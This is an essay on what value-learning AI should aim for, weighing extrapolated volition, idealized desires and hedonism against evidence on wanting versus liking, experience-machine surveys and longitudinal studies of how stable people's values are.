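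Extrapolated volition goes further than these accounts because it also changes people's characters, lets them develop together and looks for agreement among them. Brandt and Railton wanted to explain what a person's good is, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to give a machine a starting point that people could later replace. A flaw that matters in a theory of a person's good might therefore be tolerable in the machine's starting point.

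### Why a subjectivist should idealize

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel quotes and answers, David Enoch asked why subjectivists correct people's desires at all. It makes sense to check a watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, if the woman's attitudes make things good for her, it isn't clear what would be wrong with the attitudes she already has.

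If subjectivists rely on actual desires, their theory implies that the doomed marriage is good for the bride. Idealized desires give more plausible answers, but Enoch thinks the natural reason to idealize is that there is an independent right answer to find, which subjectivists deny. The plausibility of the answers isn't enough to justify idealizing, since someone could rig many different theories to produce them.

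Sobel replies that information helps people form desires about the options themselves. The organizers of a careful ice cream tasting vary the order of the flavors and let people cleanse their palates, so that they taste the ice cream and not the toothpaste they used beforehand. The organizers can do this without knowing which flavor anyone ought to prefer. Similarly, the bride desires the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get.

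Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist. People often feel alienated from their actual desires, such as cravings, but seldom from the desires they would have if they knew more. For example, visitors to a city don't resent the locals for telling them which restaurants are good.

This is a convincing defense of "knew more". It justifies telling the woman that she loses an hour of sleep to the feed. It gives little support to "were more the people we wished we were", since removing her pull toward the phone would change what sort of person she is without giving her a more accurate picture of the feed. Fred might know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. To exclude that desire, Yudkowsky has to rely on Fred's wish to be free of hatred, which requires a further premise about which of Fred's desires have authority over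 the others.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealization can play. In his view, subjectivism requires idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Enoch allows that subjectivists can idealize if they offer their theory as a replacement for the ordinary idea of value. Similarly, a designer can adopt an idealization as a policy for a machine without claiming that it defines what is good.

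A designer who believes there is an independent truth about the woman's good can easily answer Enoch's question by saying that the idealization is a way to find that truth. But to test whether it works, the designer would need some cases in which the right answer is already known.

### Comparing every possible life

Sobel's defense of idealization requires the informed self to have an accurate impression of every option. Sobel had argued in 1994 that this may be impossible, using the example of a first kiss. Someone trying to compare all the first kisses they might have had could experience only one of them as a first kiss. After that, they would no longer be the inexperienced person whose reaction they wanted to know.

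David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb raised related doubts between 1988 and 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, reports that Rosati also thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. This requirement makes the problem worse, because the more lives the informed self has experienced, the less it may have in common with the person it is supposed to advise. But if it forgets each life before trying the next, it can't compare them from memory.

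One way around this is to have several informed versions of the woman vote. Each would be familiar with a different life she could lead, for example as a baker, a nurse or a sailor.

| Informed version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lived as a baker | Baker | Nurse | Sailor |
| Has lived as a nurse | Nurse | Sailor | Baker |
| Has lived as a sailor | Sailor | Baker | Nurse |

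Baker beats nurse by two votes to one, nurse beats sailor by two to one, and sailor beats baker by two to one. The order of voting therefore decides how she should live. If they vote on baker and nurse first, baker wins and then loses to sailor. If they start with nurse and sailor, nurse wins and then loses to baker. *Aggregating moral preferences* examines the corresponding problem for communities of idealized moral advisors, namely what the moral facts would be if the advisors still disagreed.

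This is a serious objection to a theory that defines a person's good as the verdict of one fully informed self. It is less serious for a machine with a limited task. To help the woman decide whether to keep her phone in the bedroom, the machine only has to compare a few similar lives, most of which she can imagine fairly well. Yudkowsky asks for approximate predictions of what people would agree on, not perfect simulations of them.

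### Choosing the idealization

Someone still has to decide which idealization procedure to use, and each obvious way of deciding has a problem.

The woman could know everything about sleep, attention and the feed and still not know how much an hour of fun is worth compared with a clear head in the morning. The order in which she learns things might also matter, even if she ends up with the same information. If she spends a month in a monastery and then a summer with filmmakers, she may come to see most videos as distractions. If she meets the filmmakers first, she may see the same videos as a craft and find the monastery dull.

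If she chose the procedure herself, her choice might depend on the time of day, since she trusts her relaxed judgment at ten in the evening and her sober judgment at seven in the morning. If her present choice were final, she also couldn't be mistaken about it, which is odd because the point of idealizing was to correct mistakes in her present views.

Letting her idealized self choose the procedure would be circular, because she would first need a procedure for finding out what that self is like. Yudkowsky recognizes that a person likewise can't learn what wisdom is by asking what they would think if they were wiser. The essay's solution is to start by giving the person more knowledge and faster thought, neither of which presupposes a definition of wisdom. The resulting person then defines wisdom, and the process repeats until the answer stops changing.

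Let $F(I)$ be the procedure that the woman would choose after undergoing procedure $I$. The process stops when

$$F(I) = I$$

Many procedures could meet this condition. One that indoctrinated her into loving the feed and trusting indoctrination would meet it. The result may therefore depend on which procedure she starts with. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable ones, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But then someone has to judge what counts as good without relying on the procedures.

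Some indeterminacy is harmless. Plausible procedures might give different answers about how many evenings the woman should spend on her phone, yet all imply that she shouldn't devote her life to counting her bathroom tiles. If procedures converge more on what to avoid than on what to pursue, that is another reason to give distant extrapolations more weight when they rule out an option than when they recommend one.

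Always deferring to a better version of oneself also seems too passive. Suppose the woman accepts that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. Under this rule, she should now do whatever she is going to do. She still has to make up her mind, and no prediction can do it for her. Yudkowsky similarly warns that if people always consulted their extrapolated volitions instead of inventing their own philosophies, eventually the only thing they could learn from those volitions would be that people consult them.

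This matters for value learning because some of the woman's values may not exist until she decides on them. A machine could predict what she would decide in a monastery and among filmmakers. If the predictions differ, no amount of data about her present self will show which one reflects her real values. The machine could still leave the decision to her, as Yudkowsky's phrase about convergence implies.

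### Twenty choices and a million targets

Yudkowsky's definition leaves many details for a designer to settle, including whether to extrapolate each person's wishes before or after looking for agreement. The post *CEV* argues for finding agreement first, because further extrapolation would drive people apart. For example, a Marxist and a libertarian may behave much alike in everyday life but would design very different universes. A commenter argues for extrapolating first, because people have become more cooperative over history and might continue to do so.

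In his essay, Yudkowsky also asks whether the procedure should extrapolate from infants as they are or assume that they will grow up into ordinary adults. He asks, too, whether it should look for the best outcome or one that is good enough, and whether the simulated people should be allowed to be conscious.

Suppose there are 20 such choices, each of which takes one bit to record, and the rest of the procedure takes $B$ bits. Every complete procedure then takes $B + 20$ bits, and the number of procedures is

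$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

A simplicity prior gives each of the more than one million targets the same weight, $2^{-(B+20)}$, so it doesn't favor any of them over another. This holds even though the 20 bits add very little to a procedure that might take 200,000.

A different programming language might make one answer to each question, the default, shorter than the other. If the default takes half a bit, the alternative takes about 1.77 bits. The procedure with all 20 defaults is then the most probable, but it has only $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, of the total weight of the million procedures. The 20 procedures that depart from it in a single choice together have about eight times its weight. And an answer's shortness in some language is hardly a reason to extrapolate infants one way rather than the other.

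More data about the woman may not help us choose between the procedures either, because they may differ only about situations she will never be in, such as thinking for centuries or living in a society that had grown up together.

The number of targets could be misleading if most of the choices don't affect the result. If only five of the 20 do, there are 32 different results, each reached by 32,768 procedures. If every procedure leads to the same conclusion, the problem disappears. Showing that they all do would take evidence that the short description of a procedure doesn't provide.

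A simplicity prior gives shorter procedures more weight than longer ones. Suppose a lighter idealization corrects only the woman's factual beliefs and needs three of the 20 choices. If it otherwise takes the same $B$ bits, it has $2^{17}$, or 131,072, times the weight of any one of the full procedures. So among idealizations that fit her behavior equally well, the prior gives more weight to those that change her least. This somewhat supports the worry that simplicity pulls a learner toward present preferences, although correcting a person's beliefs alone can greatly change what they want.

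Yudkowsky also measured the programmers' power in bits. If the first attempt at extrapolation gave an unacceptable result, they might try two others. Choosing among three attempts would give them $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky thought they should be extremely reluctant to make 16 attempts, which would give them 4 bits. Programmers who looked at the results of all million procedures and picked their favorite would have 20 bits. If they made the 20 choices without looking at the results, their choices could still determine the outcome, but they couldn't use them to get the outcome they wanted.

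### The authority of present commitments

Some of what people want is not a guess about what a wiser version of themselves would want. For example, a woman may want to be available for her sister's Thursday calls because she promised to be. Suppose a machine predicts that after a century of reflection, she would care about everyone equally and no longer put her sister first. She doesn't have to conclude that the promise is a mistake, because she has learned nothing new about the calls, the burden of taking them, or her sister. She has learned only that a very different person with her memories would disagree.

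The more settled her own view is, the more she could lose by deferring to that person. If she can't decide between two jobs, more reflection could help her a lot, and she has little to lose. If she is sure about her sister, reflection might take away something she cares about and give her something she wouldn't recognize as a gain. Yudkowsky is also uneasy about very distant extrapolations, and would want a comprehensible reason before turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition.

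She can still revise her commitment when she learns new facts. If she learned that her sister finds the calls a burden and answers only out of guilt, she would probably want to stop, because she cares about her sister. So she can welcome the "knew more" condition while resisting a procedure that changes what she cares about.

Rosati's approach, as Sobel describes it, relies on what a person would want under conditions that the person finds authoritative, at least when sober and aware. The woman might accept the judgment of a well-rested version of herself who had read the research on sleep, but not that of a version who had spent a century in a simulation. The procedure therefore takes account of her present views without counting every craving, but those views may conflict or be mistaken.

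The main argument against protecting present commitments is that terrible commitments can be as settled as good ones. Slaveholders built their lives and loyalties around slavery. Yudkowsky wants the machine to discover which of today's ordinary practices will look as bad to later generations as slavery looks now, and a rule that always put present commitments first would prevent it from acting on the discovery. One could limit the rule to commitments that don't wrong anyone else. The Thursday calls would clearly qualify, but the designer would have to decide what counts as wronging someone.

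### Proposals without a single extrapolated goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to the idea that humanity has a hidden shared goal that an AI should help people discover. They regard extrapolated volition as perhaps the most perfect statement of that idea. They argue that people disagree about basic values, that more knowledge or time to think won't necessarily change that, and that societies work because norms, laws and courts help people manage their conflicts. They conclude that an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, as people do when they behave one way with friends and another at the office.

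As a criticism of Yudkowsky, this goes a little too far. He says in the essay that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the project should fail safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise limits the AI to what most people would predictably agree on, such as not being turned into paperclips, without assuming they would agree about pizza toppings. Leibo and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that the area of agreement is large enough to guide an AI through most of what it will do.

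But they acknowledge that norms can be unjust. Many people once considered slavery appropriate. An AI that learned only prevailing norms would have no basis for objecting, so it would need another standard, which might come from reflection. Norms also don't resolve the woman's private conflict between her evenings and her mornings, since most people would consider either choice appropriate.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their revealed preferences. They give the example of watching videos late at night, a choice people make in the moment under the influence of products built to profit from them. They propose that AI should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Once it meets these requirements, it can adapt to different cultures and values.

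The constraints Kazeev and Phan propose would hold even when they conflicted with an extrapolated volition. Suppose idealized people would approve of a doctor exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. An AI that followed their volition would exaggerate too. An AI bound by the constraints could choose its emphasis carefully but couldn't state a falsehood. Developers can also check an AI's accuracy against the world today, but nobody can check what humanity would want after centuries of reflection.

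Still, the proposal doesn't avoid idealization entirely. Kazeev and Phan defend the floor partly as what people want from AI on reflection, which is a modest claim about reflective preferences. The floor also leaves the woman's problem mostly unsolved. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines what counts as a competent answer. At ten she asks for an entertaining video and at seven she asks for help going to bed earlier, and an AI could answer both requests accurately, honestly and lawfully.

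In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose human flourishing as a target alongside safety. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't assume that reflection leads to a coherent endpoint. They draw on four kinds of theory, which explain a good life in terms of happiness, satisfied desires, a list of things such as friendship and autonomy, or the development of virtues. They wouldn't choose one theory over the others, because they expect these goods to support one another. Virtues help people reach meaningful goals, for instance, and reaching those goals makes them happy.

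This makes it harder for a machine to settle on pleasure alone. But the goods can conflict. An evening of videos might make the woman happier without improving her self-mastery, and a machine would need a way to weigh the two. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to make such decisions, and warn that an AI with hidden ideas about the good life would be paternalistic. They distinguish imposing a goal on someone from giving guidance that the person has authorized, as when a user asks an AI to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals.

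The woman could give that authorization at seven in the morning by asking the AI to block the feed after ten. If she tells it at ten to unblock the feed, the designer must already have decided whether she is withdrawing her consent or doing what she asked the AI to prevent.

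## Evidence on whether people choose for the sake of pleasure

A designer could avoid choosing between the woman's two requests if both served a single aim. Perhaps she blocks the feed at seven because regret is unpleasant, and unblocks it at ten because the feed is pleasant. A machine could then add up the pleasure and displeasure and pick the better evening. This hedonic account had the shortest description in the invented phone example, but it predicted her choices less well than the other two accounts, so it led them only while data were scarce.

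Psychological hedonism is the claim that people always act to gain pleasure or avoid pain. It differs from hedonism about well-being, the claim that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. A learner's predictions depend only on psychological hedonism, which experiments on motivation test fairly directly. Most of the relevant surveys concern hedonism about well-being.

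### Wanting without liking

To find out whether animals pursue things because they are pleasant, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't rely on pursuit. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes one for taste. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. A researcher can therefore put a solution into a rat's mouth and score its facial reactions, whether or not the rat would have crossed the cage to get it.

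In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested this by destroying 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two brain regions central to reward in rats. The rats stopped eating, drinking and seeking rewards, but they licked their lips at sugar as much as before. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their expressions weren't just fixed reflexes. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more.

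Robinson and Berridge call these two processes "liking" and "wanting". Wanting in this sense is a pull toward a reward or a cue for it, and a person may be unaware of the pull. In people, too, liking can persist when wanting declines. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who have become apathetic about food still rate chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as highly as other people do.

A more extreme experiment made rats seek out pain. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used a laser to activate neurons in the central amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimeters of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats got fewer than 2 shocks a day on average over three days. They kicked bedding at the rod, as rats do to bury a threat, and then avoided it. Stimulated rats got about 14 shocks a day. When a barrier blocked their way, they climbed over it and touched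 the rod 10 to 12 times in 20 minutes. Their shocks fell to 2 or 3 on a day without the laser and rose above 11 when it was turned back on.

A hedonist could reply that the laser felt good and the rats put up with the shocks to get it. To check, the researchers let the rats switch on the laser without shocks, by touching a spout or poking their noses into a hole. Many did, but 11 showed no interest, and those rats had sought out the rod almost as often as the others. The group was too small to rule out that pleasure from the laser contributed to the rats' seeking out the rod.

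An earlier experiment, *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, gave rats a choice between sugar and cocaine. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse. So how strongly an animal pursues a reward can depend on what its brain has paired with the reward instead of on how pleasant the reward is.

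### What addiction shows

The traditional explanation of addiction is that people first take a drug for pleasure and later take it to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that both happen but doubt that these motives explain the most compulsive cases. People often relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine withdrawal can be mild and brief. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes until near the end of a long flight, when they can expect to smoke soon. If the craving came from a need for relief, it should have grown throughout the flight.

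Their own theory is that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to reminders of the drug. This increases wanting but not liking, and can last for years. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable. A learner that relied on pleasure alone would have missed the increase in wanting.

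People sometimes choose a drug without noticing any pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low for them to feel, and they said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally. In fact, they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Medication can have a similar effect. Up to 45 percent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or use the internet. Some patients take far more of another dopamine medication than their doctors prescribe, even though they like it no more than other patients do.

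Habit can't explain all this, because people with addictions often find ingenious new ways to get money and drugs, which a fixed routine wouldn't produce. A hedonic account that puts only pleasure in the reward function and attributes the rest to planning errors would therefore need a planner that pursues the drug flexibly, as if it were a goal. The account would then contain most of what an account of present wants contains, and would no longer be much shorter.

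These cases are far from typical. According to Robinson and Berridge, only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4 percent of patients prescribed opioids for pain do, counting all problematic use. Pleasure, company and relief may fully explain why many others take drugs. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes wanting and liking as generally rising and falling together, except in special cases such as addiction.

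There is also an evolutionary reason to expect pleasure and choice to go together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory of motivation, in which genes specify certain things as rewards, and that one specification makes an animal both work for them and enjoy getting them. Evolution then doesn't have to build the two responses separately. The theory makes pleasure a good first guess about what someone will pursue, but it doesn't explain why the rats climbed a barrier to get a shock.

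### A signal that guides choice need not be pleasure

If neuroscientists found a single signal in the woman's brain that predicted everything she did, that signal might not be pleasure. The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes describes another possibility in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. In his model, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a valence, which is a single positive or negative number. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it. The same plan can have different valences depending on how someone thinks about it. Going to the gym may appeal to a person as a way to keep a New Year's resolution but not as a trip to somewhere loud, cold and smelly.

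Byrnes distinguishes valence from hedonic tone, which is roughly how pleasant or unpleasant a moment feels. Hedonic tone is only one of the things that determine valence. The other is a guess that the brain has learned from experience. A simple version of the model is

$$V = w\,g + (1-w)\,h$$

where $V$ is valence, $g$ is the learned guess, $h$ is hedonic tone, and $w$ is the weight on the guess. Suppose that by eleven in the evening the feed has started to bore the woman, so $h = -1$, but her brain has learned to expect good things from it, so $g = 3$. If $w = 0.7$, then $V = 2.1 - 0.3 = 1.8$, and she keeps scrolling without enjoying it. Someone who is cold and climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater is in a similar position, since they want to go but get no pleasure from the climb.

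In this model, hedonic tone also trains the guess, so things that have felt good acquire positive valence. Byrnes holds this part of the theory tentatively, but it would explain why pleasure and choice usually go together and why they sometimes don't.

A hedonist could define pleasure as whatever has positive valence. That would make psychological hedonism true by definition, much like the greedy pair, in which the woman wants to do whatever she does. Pleasure defined this way would also be a dangerous target for a machine, which could raise the valence of the feed until she never put it down, whether or not she enjoyed it.

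### The experience machine

People may also care about things other than their own experiences. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether people should plug in for life, and expected most to refuse. It is hard to see why they would refuse if they cared only about how life feels.

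The philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 people whether they would plug into the experience machine, and only 16 percent said they would. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version of the question, and 71 percent preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey ignored the terms of the question, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, so their refusals are weak evidence. Without them, but with everyone who accepted still included, about 78 percent refused.

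Another possibility is that people prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or leave for reality. Of the 24 students told that reality meant a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay. Of the 24 told that it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco, 50 percent did.

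De Brigard concluded that attachment to the status quo could explain why people usually refuse to enter the machine, and it probably explains some of those refusals. But in the reversed version, people are already in the machine, so the same attachment favors staying. Half the students were still willing to leave their familiar life for one in Monaco.

Weijers tried to keep status quo bias from favoring either option by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for the rest of his life and won't remember choosing. Of 82 people, 54.5 percent said the machine would be best for him. Weijers also compared two versions of the thought experiment that involved a stranger to isolate the effect of the status quo, and found a difference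 of about 12 percentage points.

Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's life would be much more pleasant in the machine, so someone could think that reality matters in itself and still advise him to give it up for so much pleasure. Rowland therefore told 81 people that life inside and outside the machine would be equally long and happy.

| Version | People asked | Chose the machine |
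|---|---|---|
| Nozick's question (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay, or leave for prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Stay, or leave for Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine more pleasant (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally pleasant (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

Only 8 of Rowland's 81 participants chose the machine, and 7 of those had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A strict hedonist should have been indifferent between the machine and reality. The survey had no box for indifference, but participants could explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

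If the two lives are equally pleasant, a hedonic account gives each answer a probability of one half, so recording these 81 answers takes 81 bits. An account that gives a 90 percent probability to choosing reality takes about 38 bits. Adding a preference for reality therefore shortens the total description if the preference takes fewer than about 43 bits to state.

The surveys are weaker evidence about what people would do, because nobody had to enter a tank and the questions about Boris were about what was best for him, not what people would choose. People are also inconsistent. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and presents evidence that philosophers aren't immune to such biases.

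Even attachment to the status quo may be rational. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to stay where they are to keep their existing relationships. If the woman refused to enter a machine because her real sister wouldn't be on the other end of the Thursday calls, she would be expressing a preference about her sister. A pleasure account can't explain that preference if the simulated calls feel the same.

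### Values learned from reward

Pleasure could still explain where such values come from. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that an agent receives now, whereas the value of a situation depends on the rewards the agent expects to follow. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that human values are concepts that people form from situations that rewarded them in the past and then come to value for their own sake. As a child, the woman may have found her sister comforting and fun. Now she cares about her sister even on nights when the call is dull. Values of this kind can outlast the original reward, while purely instrumental ones fade.

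Sotala suggests building a value learner that first learns what a person finds rewarding, then maps the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and uses the map to rank possible outcomes. The learner would evaluate its own actions in the same way. For example, it would rule out rewiring the person's brain to make everything feel rewarding if that went against the person's values.

The proposal relies mainly on liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion than a value. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture. This normative assumption would discount the woman's pull toward a feed that bores her, but it could also discount things she endorses. For example, a commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, values shopping for a sick friend despite finding it annoying to think about.

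In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and David Lorell instead think that people treat reward as evidence about what they value, much as they treat what they see as evidence about the world. Their example is someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, which is evidence that escamoles are good. Then the person learns that escamoles are ant larvae and feels disgusted, which is evidence against. Next, the person hears that escamoles are healthy and feels nothing, but thinks better of the dish because they already value health. Finally, the person reflects that people feel disgust at eating insects automatically, and decides that the disgust is weak evidence about their values.

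In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are real to the extent that assuming them gives a shorter description of the person's reward signals. It could turn out that no set of values compresses the signals well, in which case there would be no values to learn. Reward signals can also be misleading. If half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is broken, not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell think a drug rush is usually a similar fault in the reward signal.

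On this view, a simple reward signal can lead to values about things other than the signal. When a commenter asked whether values are the feelings or the things that trigger them, Wentworth answered that they are "definitely not the feelings themselves".

But the learner still has to decide which reward signals are evidence and which are faults, which raises the same problem as dividing behavior into a reward function and a planner. Byrnes objects in the comments that some people who take a drug say it's awesome and they want more, rather than that it has hijacked their reward system. People could see themselves either way, and the drug's rush alone doesn't favor one view over the other.

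Some values may not show up in reward signals at all. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Masha, who has given up her religion but still asks herself at lunch whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that part of Masha's old way of life survives in how she divides up her options. A learner that measured only how rewarding each lunch was would not record that she framed the choice as meat or dairy.

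### If reflection vindicated pleasure

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his argument depends on psychological hedonism, which people's refusals to plug in seem to contradict, and that defending psychological hedonism requires assuming unconscious desires for which there is no proof. The weaker claim that present feelings influence some choices is plausible. Some people avoid the dentist even though going would spare them pain later, and some may refuse the machine because the thought of plugging in is distressing now.

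*Contra hard moral anti-realism* goes further, claiming that people can't calculate what will feel best over a lifetime, so they follow rules of thumb such as being honest and keeping friends, and eventually mistake the rules for things that matter in themselves. If that is right, the woman might decide on reflection that she had cared about her sister only because close relationships tend to make people happy. Her present values would be complicated and her reflective ones simple, so a simplicity prior and an idealization procedure could both lead to the reflective ones.

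But learning where a value came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. The woman could accept that her sister's company once trained her brain to care, and go on caring. Rowland's participants hadn't reflected for long, so their answers can't show what they would conclude after years of thought, only that many people start with a preference for reality that reflection would have to overturn to lead them to hedonism.

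Even if reflection did lead her to hedonism, pleasure might not give the shortest explanation of her behavior, because the planner would still have to account for the evenings when she scrolled while bored or kept a promise she didn't enjoy keeping.

### What a learner would see

None of these studies measured what share of everyday choices pleasure fails to predict. The known failures are mostly in addiction, in patients on certain medications, and in hypothetical choices that separate pleasure from reality. Ordinary life rarely separates the two. A good call with the woman's sister is both real and enjoyable, so a learner doesn't need to determine which matters to her to predict that she will answer.

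Suppose the hedonic account fails on one choice in a hundred, and an account of present wants saves 4 bits on each of those choices. At 20 choices a day, the second account saves an average of 0.8 bits a day, so it would take 250 days to make up for a description 200 bits longer. If the failures were ten times rarer, it would take almost seven years.

A learner that records only choices also has to infer the pleasure. When the woman keeps scrolling, it can assume that she is enjoying herself. Checking this would require a separate measure, such as asking her every half hour how much she is enjoying the feed and how much she wants to continue. If her enjoyment fell but her wish to continue didn't, defenders of the hedonic account would have to explain why.

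That wouldn't necessarily lead the learner to her reflective preferences. Wanting without liking is evidence that she isn't moved by pleasure at that moment, but her present wants easily explain it. People's refusals to enter the experience machine are better evidence that they value something beyond their current cravings and pleasures, but browsing histories don't record such refusals.

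## Evidence on how people's values change

Browsing histories leave out much of what people value, but some surveys measure values directly in the same people over many years. These surveys show how well people's present values predict their later ones. If the predictions were almost perfect, a learner that settled on the woman's present values would also be right about her values in ten years. It would matter whether she had arrived at her later values by reflection if her present values predicted them poorly.

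Suppose a woman rates entertainment as less important on a questionnaire at forty than she did at thirty. She may have thought about how she spends her evenings and decided that scrolling through a social media feed wasn't worth the time. She may have had a child and be too tired to scroll. She may also have new friends who look down on people who scroll, or have filled in the questionnaire on a bad day. Her rating could fall by the same amount in each case, but the lower rating is good evidence about her reflective preferences only if it fell because she thought about what she values.

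Most long-term surveys ask people to rate the importance of broad goals, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as security, hedonism and benevolence. The theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbors such as power and achievement are easy to pursue together and opposites such as conformity and self-direction conflict. Researchers often combine the ten into four groups: conservation (security, conformity and tradition), openness to change, self-transcendence (caring about other people and the environment) and self-enhancement (power and achievement).

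### How well present values predict later ones

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. For each value, they calculated rank-order stability, which is the correlation across people between their ratings in one survey and the next. This correlation averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so people's earlier ratings accounted for roughly half of the differences between them four years later.

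Rank-order stability measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, not whether their values change. If everyone rated security two points higher after four years, the correlation between the two sets of ratings would still be 1.

It also doesn't measure the order of values within a person. Suppose everyone's rating of security rises by two points and everyone's rating of stimulation falls by two. Both correlations are still 1, but anyone who used to rate stimulation higher by less than four points now rates security higher. A machine that has to choose between two things the woman cares about has to account for that reversal. Vecchione and colleagues therefore also compared each person's own ranking of the ten values from one survey to the next. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second.

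*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, analyzes two German surveys that cover longer periods. The first sample is 242 peace activists and sympathizers, whom researchers followed from about age 28 to age 46. The second is 7,833 people from a representative population survey, who answered two or three times each on average.

| Survey | People | Years covered | Gap between surveys | Rank-order stability |
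|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 | 8 | 4 years | 0.69 and 0.77 (averages) |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, activists | 242 | 18 | 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 | 26 | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |

The correlations compare each survey with the next one, so none of them measures stability over 18 or 26 years.

Some of the apparent change is noise. In the representative survey, correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 over two years (1990 to 1992) and from 0.32 to 0.50 over nine years (1995 to 2004). If people's values had drifted steadily, nine years should have lowered the correlations much more than two. The participants were about 21 in 1990, and younger people's values may change faster. But the survey also measured each group of values with just two questions, so one careless answer could change a person's score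 a lot.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite a typical correlation of 0.75 when people answer the same questions six weeks apart, and 0.56 after one to two years. Few people reconsider their values in six weeks, so most of the gap between 0.75 and 1 is probably noise. Dividing by 0.75 roughly corrects for this noise and raises the one-to-two-year correlation to about 0.75. The same correction raises Vecchione and colleagues' average correlations to 0.92 and 1.03. A correlation can't exceed 1, so their questionnaire must have been less noisy than the one behind the six-week figure. Values are therefore more stable than the raw correlations suggest, but a correction borrowed from another study can't establish how much more.

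### Whether the changes have a direction

If reflection gradually improves people's values, their value ratings should show some trend. Smallenbroek and Stanciu looked for trends in panel survey data collected from 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. About half of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, and the other half from differences in the same person's answers across years. The researchers see this as evidence that values keep changing in adulthood.

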